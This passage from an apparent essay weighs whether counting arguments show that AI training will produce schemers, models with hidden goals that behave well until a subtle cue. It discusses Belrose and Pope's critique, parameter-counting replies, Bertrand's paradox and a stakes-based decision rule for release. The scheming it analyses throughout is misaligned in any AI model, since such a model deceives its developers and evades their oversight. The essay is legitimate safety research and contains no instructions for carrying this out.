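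The failure of the counting argument is not enough to support that estimate, because refuting an argument for something does not provide evidence against it. Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence, though very briefly. They say that trained networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would have difficulty with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. The first point has weakened since 2024, because current agents write out long chains of reasoning and so do not have to complete them in a single pass.

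They also deny that there are definite goals to count. In their view, goals are labels for patterns of behaviour, so if a frog snaps at both flies and small black dots, there is no hidden fact about which it is after. But the two descriptions predict different behaviour when dots appear that are not flies, and the dispute about scheming is about what models will do in such unfamiliar cases.

### Counting settings instead of functions

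In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work Carlsmith draws on, and other defenders of the argument replied that one should count the settings of a network's parameters, not the functions it can compute. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of them. For example, if a function needs only five of a program's 20 bits, the other 15 can take any value, so 32,768 programs compute it, compared with just one for a function that needs all 20. A simple rule such as addition can therefore have more parameter settings than a vast number of memorising functions combined, so the argument no longer implies that networks fail to generalise.

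This defends the method but doesn't establish the conclusion about scheming, which now depends on how much of the parameter space schemers occupy. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that they occupy a lot of it, because a schemer's goal can be whatever happens to be in its memory. Carlsmith suspects that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs any such advantage.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a method for estimating the chance that randomly drawn parameters would behave almost exactly like a given trained network, and applies it to a small language model. Settling the dispute would require the total probability of all schemers that perform well and of all non-schemers that perform well. The method needs an example network to start from, and nobody has one for most of these.

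Evidence on which solutions training favours is mixed. Another commenter on the essay reports that in CoinRun, where the trained agent ignored the coin, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. The agent learned the intended rule, although many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. But *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that training can settle on a simple, misaligned solution even when the only ideal solution for the data is aligned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the chance that training produces harmful long-term goals "ranges from very unlikely to plausible", depending on what training favours and where people use the model.

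*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox. If we inscribe an equilateral triangle in a circle and pick a chord of the circle at random, the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until we know how the chord is picked. The chance is ⅓ if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, ½ if we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and ¼ if we pick its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

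A commenter objects that almost any way of spreading probability over possible minds gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless we deliberately favour them. The post's author replies that most possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would presumably produce no legs, yet it was not hard for natural selection to make legs common. We don't know whether selecting for harmless AI is similarly easy. The author accepts that counting possible minds provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people train AI systems.

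This seems right, so counting has not settled whether safe or unsafe behaviour is more likely. The existence proofs don't show how often either occurs, and a count can show this only when combined with a premise about what training favours. Researchers have to study training to establish that premise.

### Acting under unequal stakes

Someone can accept all this and still decide to be cautious, because a decision depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a system now instead of after more safety work, *L* the loss if it turns out to be a schemer, and *p* the probability that it is one. If the extra work would prevent the loss, releasing the system now is better on average only if

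*p* < *B*/*L*.

If the loss is ten times the benefit, the threshold is 10%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate of 25% should then wait, and someone who accepts Belrose and Pope's 0.1% should go ahead. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.01% and both should wait, even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 250. The case for waiting is weaker if the extra work would achieve little.

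Because the stakes can dominate in this way, people's choices may be weak evidence of what they believe. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* proposes a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence does not kill everyone and loses one cent if it does. Accepting the bet implies a probability, as the commenter points out, but only that the chance of survival is above about one in 100 billion, so optimists and pessimists would both take it. The commenter also mentions having a growing mole checked for cancer. That is sensible even if the mole is probably harmless, and the appointment is no evidence that it is cancer.
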